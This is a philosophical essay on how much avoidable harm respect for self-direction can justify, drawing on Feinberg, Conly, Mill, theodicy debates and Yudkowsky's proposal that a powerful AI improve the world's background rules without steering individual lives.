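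## How much avoidable harm self-direction can justify

An AI that lets the nurse take a risky year away from the ward gives up some of her welfare for the sake of her self-direction. It would give up far more by letting her cross a mountain range alone in winter. Self-direction could have final value and still be worth too little to justify letting her go.

### Absolute priority, thresholds and weighing

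On an absolute view, nobody may override a competent adult's informed choice about her own life for her own good, however much harm that would prevent. On a threshold view, her choice has priority until the likely harm reaches a certain level, after which preventing the harm has priority. On a weighing view, we decide each case without a fixed threshold, by comparing what she would gain and lose if overridden and counting self-direction among the losses.

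Feinberg, who compared a person to a sovereign state, was the best-known modern defender of the absolute view. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2003) describes how Feinberg gave it up. In 1986 he called sovereignty "an all or nothing concept", but two years later he thought it too extreme to be plausible to give a person's own good no weight. He accepted that her good is always a relevant reason for interfering with her, although it rarely outweighs her liberty.

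An example with invented numbers shows how the views differ. In one country, a million adults climb mountains, knowing the danger, and 1,000 of them die climbing each year. Infections also kill 1,000 small children a year. A benevolent power could prevent the climbing deaths only by closing the mountains, but it could prevent the infections by making the germs harmless.

A climber's risk of dying is 1 in 1,000 a year. If each climber who dies loses 40 years of life, a year of climbing shortens a climber's life by about 15 days on average. Suppose the pleasure of that year's climbing is worth 10 days of life to her. If only pleasure and survival mattered, closing the mountains would leave her about 5 days better off each year.

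| View | Close the mountains? | Make the germs harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | No, however many climbers die | Yes |
| Threshold at a yearly risk of 1 in 100 | No, because the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Weighing | Only if making this choice herself is worth less than about 5 days of life a year | Yes |

The threshold has to apply to each person's risk, not to the total number of deaths. Otherwise the power might ban a fairly safe hobby because millions enjoy it and allow a deadly one that has only ten followers. Any exact figure will also be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. Weighing harm against self-direction avoids a sudden cut-off, but it requires putting a value on self-direction, and nobody knows how to do that. The small sums that people pay to rely on their own quiz answers don't measure what a climber's freedom is worth.

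All three views favour stopping the infections, because the children never chose the risk. Making the germs harmless leaves everyone free to make the decisions about their own lives that they could make before, and it gives 1,000 more people a year a future to direct. Someone who values self-direction above everything else has an extra reason to support it. Medical researchers would lose the chance to defeat the disease themselves, which may be a real loss, but we wouldn't let a researcher hide a rival's vaccine so that she could discover her own.

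The power might instead have to vaccinate children whose parents object. That would take a decision away from the parents, but the decision is about the child's body and future. The absolute view protects people's choices about their own lives, so it gives parents no right to refuse.

### Conly's case against autonomy

The climbers know the odds, but they may not have taken them in. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, argues that autonomy is worth less than people lose through their own bad choices. Suppose the man next to you is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and he doesn't believe your warning. Conly would grab his arm, and she thinks many ordinary choices resemble his. She would ban cigarettes, make people save more and limit their debts. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

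1. People often choose means that defeat their own goals, because of errors that education and willpower don't reliably correct.
2. Warnings and nudges leave the bad option open, so many people will still take it.
3. The government may remove an option when doing so brings people more benefit than cost, including the cost of their resentment.
4. Removing some options, such as cigarettes, would pass this test.

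Conly wants to help people reach the goals they already have. She also thinks everybody makes these errors, so no group has a claim to rule the rest. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked despite decades of warnings. She suggests that smokers give too little weight to the distant future, or reason that ten more years of cigarettes won't hurt them because the first ten cigarettes didn't. Her other main example is pensions. Most people want a comfortable retirement, yet employees tend to keep whatever arrangement their employer has set as the default. Conly concludes that they never get around to changing it.

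Later research makes the pension mistake look smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that began automatically enrolling new employees, automatically raising their contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income when measured with the methods of early studies, but by 0.6% once the researchers allowed for job changes, withdrawals and later decisions.

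One reason for the fall is that employees who were not automatically enrolled increased their contributions over time, so they were less passive than Conly supposed. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, likewise found that the gains from automatic enrolment had shrunk after three years. He estimates that people behave as if changing their arrangement cost them about $250. That is a modest sum, and someone who can catch up later may have good reason to put off the paperwork.

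Another reason for the fall supports Conly. Employees who left a firm cashed out 42% of their pension savings, so the nudge often failed to keep their money saved for retirement. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, also found that nudges are weak on average. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. The research blog Data Colada argues that an average across such different nudges is meaningless. Even if the average is informative, it doesn't show that bans would do more good.

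The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the argument that human error justifies paternalism. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he accuses researchers of seeing biases where there are none. He finds little evidence that the alleged biases make people poorer, sicker or less happy, and he thinks teaching works better than Conly allows. In one study, only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from the usual percentages how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have cancer. After they learned to restate the percentages as numbers of women, 87% could.

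These criticisms weaken the claim that people are generally irrational, but they do less to weaken the case for banning cigarettes. We don't need laboratory evidence of bias to know that smoking kills people and that many smokers wish they had never started. Gigerenzer objects that talk of biases blames people's minds for harm done by the tobacco industry. But Conly would rather stop companies from making cigarettes than punish smokers, so her ban could be justified even if she is wrong to blame smoking on bias.

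*Against Paternalism*, a reply to Conly, objects that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously, not just caring about their welfare. This objection concerns what others may do to us, but Conly's argument about value also has a gap. People's mistakes show that freedom leads to harm, but freedom can still be worth having despite that harm. If directing one's own life has final value, her test must also count the loss of self-direction against every ban.

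Counting self-direction as a basic value probably wouldn't rule out a cigarette ban. A ban removes one option, while addiction and early death take away much more of a person's control over her future. Counting it matters more for marriage and work, which Conly would leave alone, partly because nobody can predict who will be happy with whom or in which career, and partly because losing the partner or job they wanted would harm people so much. A perfect benefactor can make those predictions, so the only remaining reason to leave the nurse's choices alone would be the harm to her. If that harm were only disappointment, the benefactor could make up for it with a happier marriage.

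Pope offers the nurse more protection. He would allow paternalism towards someone who knows what she is doing only if seven conditions hold. The interference must protect her from significant harm, be likely to work, do less harm than it prevents, and restrict her as little as possible. There must be no morally better alternative. She must have either little interest in doing the thing or a strong interest that is irrational. Finally, there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions hold.

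A perfect benefactor would automatically meet the conditions about evidence and success. But if the nurse has good reasons for wanting a year away from the ward and would suffer only some regret, the benefactor should still let her go. If she wanted to spend the year on something that would probably kill her, the benefactor's decision should depend on how much it mattered to her and whether her reasons made sense.

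### If only experience counts

Conly gives self-direction little weight because it so often leads people away from what they want. Hedonists give it no weight of its own. Imagine two nurses who have the same experiences for eighty years. Both feel that they are running their own lives, but a hidden benefactor has arranged everything for one of them. Hedonists think their lives are equally good, because neither life ever feels better or worse than the other. In the climbing example, hedonists would close the mountains unless the climbers' frustration cancelled out the benefit of the 5 days they would gain.

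If most of us would still prefer life without the benefactor, hedonists can explain that preference as a habit we learned under worse controllers.

In his 1970 essay "Death", Thomas Nagel suggested a reply that doesn't depend on experience machines. It is natural to think that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, rather than the other way around. Similarly, when the student learns that her father bribed the examiner, she is upset that her work made no difference to her grade. If only her feelings mattered, the only thing to regret would be that she found out.

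A hedonist will say that this reaction is another useful habit. But a dislike of pain is also useful, and hedonists don't conclude that pain is harmless. They can answer that we know pain is bad just by feeling it, whereas nobody can feel the difference between the two nurses' lives. That shows that pain is a more certain evil than a loss of control, but not that it is the only kind of evil.

Someone who is unsure whether hedonists are right has reason to give self-direction less weight. Suppose she would otherwise value a climber's freedom to choose at 8 days of life a year, but thinks there is an even chance that it is worth nothing in itself. She might then value it at 4 days, which is too little to justify keeping the mountains open to climbers.

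### Does freedom justify permitting atrocities?

Some religious thinkers value freedom far more highly. They ask why a good and almighty God would permit slavery and torture, and answer that he couldn't give people free will without letting them misuse it. If freedom is worth that much, it seems to outweigh almost any harm.

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen tests this answer with the case of Dominick, a small boy who screamed for his mother to stop the man torturing him. If God was right not to interfere with the torturer's free will, a neighbour who heard the screams would apparently have had the same reason to stay at home. Yet almost everyone thinks she should have broken down the door if she could. Either the torturer's freedom is worth less than the boy's safety, or God has a reason to hold back that the neighbour lacks.

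The victim's freedom is also at stake. Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, accepts that God might let people imagine a terrible crime, intend it and take the first steps. But he thinks a good God would prevent the last step, in which the victim suffers the consequences. A would-be murderer whom God stopped would lose one option and could still direct the rest of his life, while the victim of a murder God allowed would lose every choice she would have gone on to make. So even if self-direction were the only thing of value, there would be a strong case for stopping him.

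David Lewis imagined a prisoner in the Gulag who prays for rescue. God refuses, because saving him would make Stalin's choice between good and evil less significant. *Defending the Free Will Defense*, by a philosopher who doesn't believe in God, replies that weighing the prisoner's rescue against Stalin's choice is the wrong comparison. It argues that Alvin Plantinga's well-known version of the free-will defense doesn't depend on valuing Stalin's choice so highly. If God stopped Stalin, countless other people would face different situations and make different free choices, and it is possible that the resulting world would be worse overall.

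According to the article, Plantinga's assumptions are false, but they only need to be *possible* to show that God's existence doesn't contradict the existence of evil. Their mere possibility doesn't establish how much freedom is worth. Similarly, the neighbour can't excuse staying at home by saying that a rescue might conceivably have led to something worse.

The best theistic answer to Maitzen's challenge is that stopping one crime is different from stopping them all. Maitzen discusses William Hasker's claim that morality would lose much of its significance if God prevented all seriously harmful behaviour. After the neighbour breaks down the door, other people can still do great harm or prevent it, but nobody could do either if God always intervened. The father in Swinburne's example leaves his elder son in charge of the younger because he wants the elder to protect his brother himself.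 On this view, God holds back so that the neighbour can be responsible for the child, and she fails in that responsibility if she stays at home.

This explains why people shouldn't imitate God's restraint, but it makes the child suffer for the sake of the neighbour's responsibility. According to *Defending the Free Will Defense*, Swinburne suggested that slaves' suffering was of some use because it gave other people many free choices. Laura Ekstrom called such comments "morally repugnant". Sterba adds that we shouldn't permit horrendous wrongs in order to provide people with goods they would morally prefer to do without. A decent neighbour would prefer that the boy not suffer, even if that meant she never had the chance to rescue him.

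God could also prevent atrocities and still leave people with serious responsibilities. In a world without torture, they could still neglect a sick parent, betray a friend or ruin a business that employs a whole town. The value of responsibility might therefore justify letting people do some real harm to one another, but it is hard to see why it would require allowing slavery. A believer may think God has other reasons for allowing atrocities, but those reasons would not show that freedom justifies them.

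### Whose self-direction?

A rule that outside powers should never interfere can leave one person directing two lives, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose a married couple face twenty major decisions, ten about his life and ten about hers, and the husband makes all twenty because he controls the money. A benefactor who stays out of the marriage leaves the wife with no say over her own future. If the benefactor makes sure she has her own money, each spouse can make the ten decisions about their own life, and the husband loses only his power over hers.

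This is compatible with Darwall's point that we may not take over one person's life to make others more self-directed, because the husband had no claim to his wife's decisions.

*Defending the Free Will Defense* describes a similar conflict that Sterba finds between rich and poor. The rich want nobody to interfere when they spend their surplus on luxuries. The poor want nobody to interfere when they take what they need to live from that surplus. The state can't protect both freedoms, and Sterba thinks the freedom of the poor matters more. A defender of property will answer that the surplus belongs to the rich, so stopping the poor from taking it doesn't restrict any freedom they were entitled to. This may be right, but it depends on a theory of who owns what. The value of self-direction alone doesn't favour the rich, because a hungry person who must take any work she can get has far less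 control over her future than a rich person who has to give up some luxuries.

In other conflicts, nobody is doing anything wrong. Suppose the nurse wants to spend her year away in another city, her husband wants to stay where he has finally found work he likes, and neither wants to live apart. Each is trying to direct their own life, and one has to give way. A benefactor could refuse to take sides, but then the outcome would probably depend on who has more savings or is more willing to shout.

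## Kinds of help that leave people in charge

A benefactor could help the nurse and her husband without choosing a city for them. It could find out what work he would get if they moved, or make sure that neither of them would be poor if they spent the year apart. They would still have to decide, but the decision would depend less on their savings. So a benevolent power can sometimes reduce suffering without taking away self-direction.

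At the end of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses help that forces nobody to do anything. He thinks people should often do a job themselves even if officials would do it better, because they learn from serving on juries, running their towns and managing charities. He would spread power as widely as efficiency allows, but have a central body collect the results of everyone's experiments and pass them on. A perfect benefactor could do this better than any government. It could tell the nurse how a thousand similar nurses fared after a year away, and let her decide.

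### Floors, targets, lessons and advice

Steering requires understanding, outcomes that depend on one's choices, and room to act. The table shows how five kinds of help offered by a benefactor would affect these three conditions for the nurse.

| Kind of help | Does she understand her situation better? | Do outcomes depend on her choices? | Does she keep room to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed minimum, the same for everyone | Yes, if she knows the rule | Yes, above the minimum | Yes, above the minimum |
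| Topping her up to a target | No | Only beyond the target | No, because the helper picked where she ends up |
| Teaching | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the teacher picks lessons to steer her |
| Advice when she asks | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the adviser picks facts to steer her |
| Changing background conditions | Not until she learns the new conditions | Yes | Yes, if the helper didn't fit the change to her |

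A guaranteed minimum and a top-up are calculated the same way, as the money example showed. The minimum leaves people more control because the helper sets it low and at the same level for everyone, so most of what they care about lies above it. It can also give a person more control than she had before. A nurse with no savings can't afford a risky year away, but she can if she knows she will always have food and a home.

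The helper can keep work worthwhile even for people who earn less than the minimum by giving everyone a flat sum, like the fixed gift in the money example, instead of making up shortfalls. If the minimum is $20,000 and the nurse earns $15,000 part-time, the flat sum costs the helper $20,000 instead of $5,000. The extra cost is a serious objection for a government, but not for a benefactor with almost unlimited wealth.

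The nurse is free to ignore advice, but a benefactor that can predict her could still steer her by choosing which true facts to mention and in what order. Suppose she would stay on the ward if it described her patients first, and leave if it described her daughter first. The benefactor can't avoid influencing her, but it can avoid choosing the order to get the outcome it wants. For instance, it could always answer the question she asked, in the same order it would use for anyone else.

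Mill's discussion of poisons suggests a reason why a benefactor that could forecast the nurse's whole life should wait until she asks before telling her. Mill would make sellers label the bottle, because he thinks the buyer can't wish not to know that it is dangerous. He would not make every buyer get a doctor's certificate, which would make the poison expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain. A label improves people's understanding without taking away an option. But people do sometimes wish not to know things about their own future. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, decline the genetic test for it.

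Changing background conditions can be the gentlest kind of help or the most controlling. If a benefactor makes germs harmless to everybody, people go on running their lives in a safer world. If it arranges for a nurse's old friend to call on Sunday so that she applies for a job in Leeds, it again changes only her surroundings, but it tailors that change to her.

### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky sketched a general version of harmless background help, which he called a "Nice Place to Live", in his 2004 essay on an AI that acts on humanity's improved wishes. The AI would choose a small set of background rules, meaning regularities of nature rather than regulations, and would not arrange the details of anyone's life. One existing rule he would like to replace is that people grow old, become weaker and sicker, and die. He wanted people to be able to predict the rules, use them, and learn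 all of them in a reasonable time.

He left these rules out of the AI's starting design because they were guesses, humanity might prefer to live some other way, and he thought such rules would be harder to remove than to add.

By the time of *Free to Optimize* (2009), his main suggestion for how a very powerful AI could help people had become a world with better rules. He supported it with an analogy from law. He had once thought that courts follow precedent out of respect for the past, which seemed as foolish to him as making engineers copy earlier engineers' designs. He later learned that courts also follow precedent because people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how the law will treat them. A judge who ignores precedent to get a better result in one case makes it harder for everyone else to plan.

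Yudkowsky thinks a benevolent power would cause the same trouble if it kept stepping in, because people would pray to anything that resembled a god. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane. People know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they study it and build wings. He therefore suggests that the power give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and then stop meddling. He presents this as a minimum that any rival proposal should match, and allows that something better may exist.

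The proposal does well on all three parts of steering. Suppose the new rule is that broken bones heal in a day. The nurse can learn this and take it into account when she goes climbing. What happens to her still depends on her route. The rule would have been the same if she had hated climbing, so nobody has used it to steer her towards or away from the mountains.

### Predictable law and the freedom to plan

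Legal philosophers had made similar arguments about human law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1960 that he is hardly subject to a lawmaker's will if he can use the lawmaker's rules as he might use his "knowledge of a law of nature". In 1964, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for governing by rules. The rules should be general, public, clear, consistent and stable. They should apply only to future conduct and demand only what people can do, and officials should follow them. Fuller thought a government that meets these requirements respects people as agents who can follow rules and answer for what they do. Raz thought that respecting people's dignity means treating them as capable of "planning and plotting their future".

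Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, called expectation a chain that joins our present and future existence. Without it, he thought, the moments of a life would be separate points instead of parts of a whole. His reasoning fits the idea of self-direction as a pattern over a whole life.

García Manrique (2007), in *Autonomy and the Rule of Law*, objects that predictable law doesn't by itself give people autonomy. He follows Raz in holding that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options. Clear, stable and public laws can permit slavery or leave people to starve. A slave who knows which acts are punished by whipping can avoid them, but he still can't run his own life.

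This is right, so the rules have to be good as well as stable. But Yudkowsky asks for improved rules, so his proposal depends only on the weaker claim that people can plan better under stable rules than under equally kind decisions made case by case. García Manrique's examples don't count against that claim.

Hayek's own argument raises a more serious difficulty. It requires that the lawmaker not know that a given person exists, in what circumstances the rules will apply to her, or how they will affect her plans. Human parliaments inevitably meet this condition for most citizens. A superintelligence might foresee the nurse's life under every possible set of rules and choose the set that keeps her on the ward. Those rules would apply to everyone, but they would control her as tightly as an order to stay.

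To avoid this, the superintelligence would have to ignore some of what it knows, as a fair examiner marks papers without looking at the names. It could compare sets of rules only by their general effects, such as how many people die of infections. Keeping the rules few would also help. If it could set only ten rules, each in one of two ways, it would have 1,024 possible worlds to choose from, far too few to pick a separate career for each of eight billion people, though it could still choose a world to suit one person.

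### Complexity, authorship and preventable tragedies

One reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that good rules could be simple, because people want improvements in complicated things. For instance, a law of nature that stopped anyone from hurting another person without consent would need something to judge what counts as hurt and as consent. The reader feared that people would still end up living under an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one, and suggested making it seem like a person, since people are good at predicting each other.

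One commenter replied that a rule can be complicated and still be easy for people to predict. A judge's reasoning is far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism, but we can anticipate it because judges think in ways similar to ours. The commenter conceded that a mind much smarter than ours would be harder to predict. The objection therefore applies strongly to rules about consent but only weakly to rules about germs and bones. A cautious power could change how bodies heal and leave questions of consent to human courts.

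Yudkowsky thinks existing law already fails his test, because no single person can know all the regulations. The eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu, however, noticed that despots tend to have simple laws, and he associated careful, complicated procedures with respect for people's dignity. Later writers have added that complicated property laws help protect people from the powerful. People who couldn't verify that their benefactor was perfect might want that protection. They might also manage without knowing every rule, as the nurse manages a mortgage with a solicitor's help, but they would then depend on their advisers' honesty.

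Another objection is that whoever writes the rules has already shaped the future. In a world where nobody aged, for example, people would have different careers, marriages and families. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI's programmers might have a huge influence on humanity's destiny, but remarks that a bird singing outside their window might too. This is little comfort, because the bird isn't choosing a future for anyone. A better answer is to let people approve the rules and change them later. Rules that people can amend are less stable than gravity, but people can still plan ahead if changes take effect only after ten years' notice.

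Fixed rules would also let some preventable tragedies happen. Even if infections were harmless and bones healed overnight, a child could still drown in a pond while a power able to lift her out did nothing. Aristotle thought general rules fit some cases so badly that a judge has to use special insight, though he wanted to keep such cases to a minimum.

The power could reduce the conflict by writing rescues into the rules, for example by making water in which small children always float. Parents would learn this as they learn that wood floats, and nobody would need to pray. If the power rescued only some drowning children, as it saw fit, parents wouldn't know how closely to watch the pond. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, judges who know that their decision will bind later judges have a reason to look for a good rule instead of favouring whichever party they feel sorry for. A power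 that treated every rescue as a precedent would likewise have to ask what would happen if it always did the same.

No one can write a rule in advance for every tragedy, and each new rule makes the set harder to learn. But valuing self-direction can't plausibly justify watching a child drown. If the existing rules don't cover such a case, the power should save the child first and write the rule afterwards. It has more reason to keep to the existing rules when an adult has knowingly risked her own life.

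### Selling oneself into slavery

The nurse might want a benefactor to run her whole life, as Valdman thinks she should, rather than rules or advice. It is unclear whether respecting her choices requires others to let her give up choosing.

Mill considers an extreme version of this in *On Liberty*, a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. He thinks courts are right to treat it as void. His argument can be set out in steps:

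1. We leave people's private choices alone out of concern for their liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that a person finds it at least bearable.
2. Someone who sells himself gives up all his later liberty in a single act.
3. Once he can't leave, the fact that he stays is no longer evidence that he finds his life bearable.
4. So neither reason for respecting his choices is a reason to hold him to the contract.

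Mill argues that people shouldn't be able to sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Gerald Dworkin, whom Andrew Sneddon quotes, thinks the main reason to refuse such contracts is to preserve people's liberty to make future choices. He suggests that this reason could justify more paternalism than readers of Mill might expect.

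In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defends Mill's ban on paternalism by distinguishing freedom from autonomy, which Dworkin conflates. Freedom is the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy is the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for them. If we stop the nurse from giving up her options, she has more freedom in the future, but we have taken a decision away from her.

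Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, offers a way to respect both a person's choice and their freedom to change it later. He points out that Mill doesn't say people should be forbidden to make slavery contracts, only that society shouldn't enforce them. Gambling debts can have the same status, so that people may bet but the winner can't sue. The philosopher C. L. Ten similarly reads Mill's argument as allowing someone to serve a master for life, provided he could leave.

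This reading also fits Mill's view of the unsafe bridge. If the danger is uncertain, Mill would warn the man and then let him cross, even though drowning would end all his future choices. So the risk of losing all future choices can't be enough reason to stop someone. The slave's case is different because his master wants the police to drag him back after he has changed his mind.

Mill sometimes went further than refusing to enforce contracts. In an 1869 letter about Chinese labourers who bound themselves to particular employers in America, he called their contracts a form of slavery and suggested making it a crime to enter into them. These contracts ran for a fixed term, so a time limit alone didn't satisfy him. Pérez Salazar explains Mill's position by the harm that bound labour does to other people in a free economy, which would make banning it a public matter rather than paternalism.

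A court that refuses to enforce a contract protects people from masters who need its help. A benefactor strong enough to keep the nurse under its control wouldn't need the court. To give her the same protection, the benefactor would have to let her go when she asked.

### Directives and vows

Sometimes, however, a promise to let a person go whenever she asks would defeat her purpose. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors, while she is well, to treat her during her next manic episode even if she objects. This instruction, a kind of advance directive, would be useless if she could cancel it during the episode. In Britain, a gambler can bar herself from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and can't lift the ban early. Both women give up some control for a while so that a passing state of mind doesn't undo their plans, and both can later decide whether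 to do it again.

Dementia is a harder case because the earlier self never comes back. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He argues that if she had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment in this condition, doctors should follow it. The directive would express her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that following it would sacrifice the woman who exists now to values she no longer holds.

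If self-direction belongs to a whole life, Dworkin has a point, since Margo's earlier plans are as much hers as her present pleasures. But Mill's argument about evidence supports Dresser. The woman with bipolar disorder can recover and say whether the treatment was what she wanted, whereas Margo could never confirm or withdraw her instruction. She would also have signed it without knowing what dementia would be like for her. An instruction to let a contented person die therefore needs much better evidence than an instruction to treat someone for two weeks.

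Religious orders have long experience of people who choose to obey. Benedict, who wrote an influential rule for monks in the sixth century, had each novice listen to the whole rule three times during his first year and told him he could leave if he couldn't keep it. Catholic law now requires at least a year as a novice and normally at least three years under temporary vows before a person takes permanent ones. Even then, a nun can ask the Church to release her, and in a liberal country the police won't bring her back if she leaves without permission.

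Permanent vows, including marriage vows, would lose much of their meaning if people reconsidered them every week. But a commitment can bind a person's conscience without forcing her to stay. The German philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt thought either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to. Mill answered that people who have encouraged others to rely on them, or who have had children together, take on obligations that they must weigh before leaving. He thought these obligations should make little difference to their legal freedom to leave, but a great difference to their moral freedom.

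People also have to be able to leave an arrangement in practice, even if they agreed to it. Mill compared the wives of his day to slaves, although they had agreed to marry. They had been taught that marriage was their natural lot, and most had no other way to support themselves. A wife who left her husband could take neither her children nor her property.

### Hiring a benefactor

Information is the easiest help for a perfect benefactor to give the nurse. Pérez Salazar says that a person who sells herself can't know how her circumstances will change or how her master will interpret the contract. The benefactor could tell the nurse both. But an accurate forecast would not let her act on what she later came to want, so she would still need a way to end the arrangement.

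Periodic renewal gives her one, but only if she can still imagine the alternative. After ten years of making no decisions, she may have lost the confidence to decide whether to renew, much as people in the fractions experiment skipped more problems after they lost their AI assistant. The benefactor may also have shaped her wish to stay.

Some precautions would make renewal a more genuine choice. The benefactor's authority should lapse unless she renews it, since people tend to keep whatever arrangement is already in place. She could run her own life for six months before deciding, and the benefactor should not try to influence her during that time. If she then renewed, she would be directing her life in broad outline, though much less than someone who had never hired a benefactor.

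Letting people hire a benefactor on these terms also partly answers another of Arneson's arguments, that a society without paternalism is unfair to those who are worst at making choices. Mill's reply, in Pérez Salazar's reconstruction, is that people learn from their mistakes, so the gap between the more and less able should narrow. But some mistakes come too late in life to learn from. Someone who keeps making mistakes could ask for help without forcing it on everyone else, though those who choose worst may also be the least likely to ask.

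A whole people would find it harder to hand itself over on fair terms. A citizen who voted against the arrangement might have nowhere else to go, and her grandchildren would never have agreed to it. Regular votes would have to give citizens much of the protection that the nurse gets from being able to leave, and each generation would need the power to end the arrangement.
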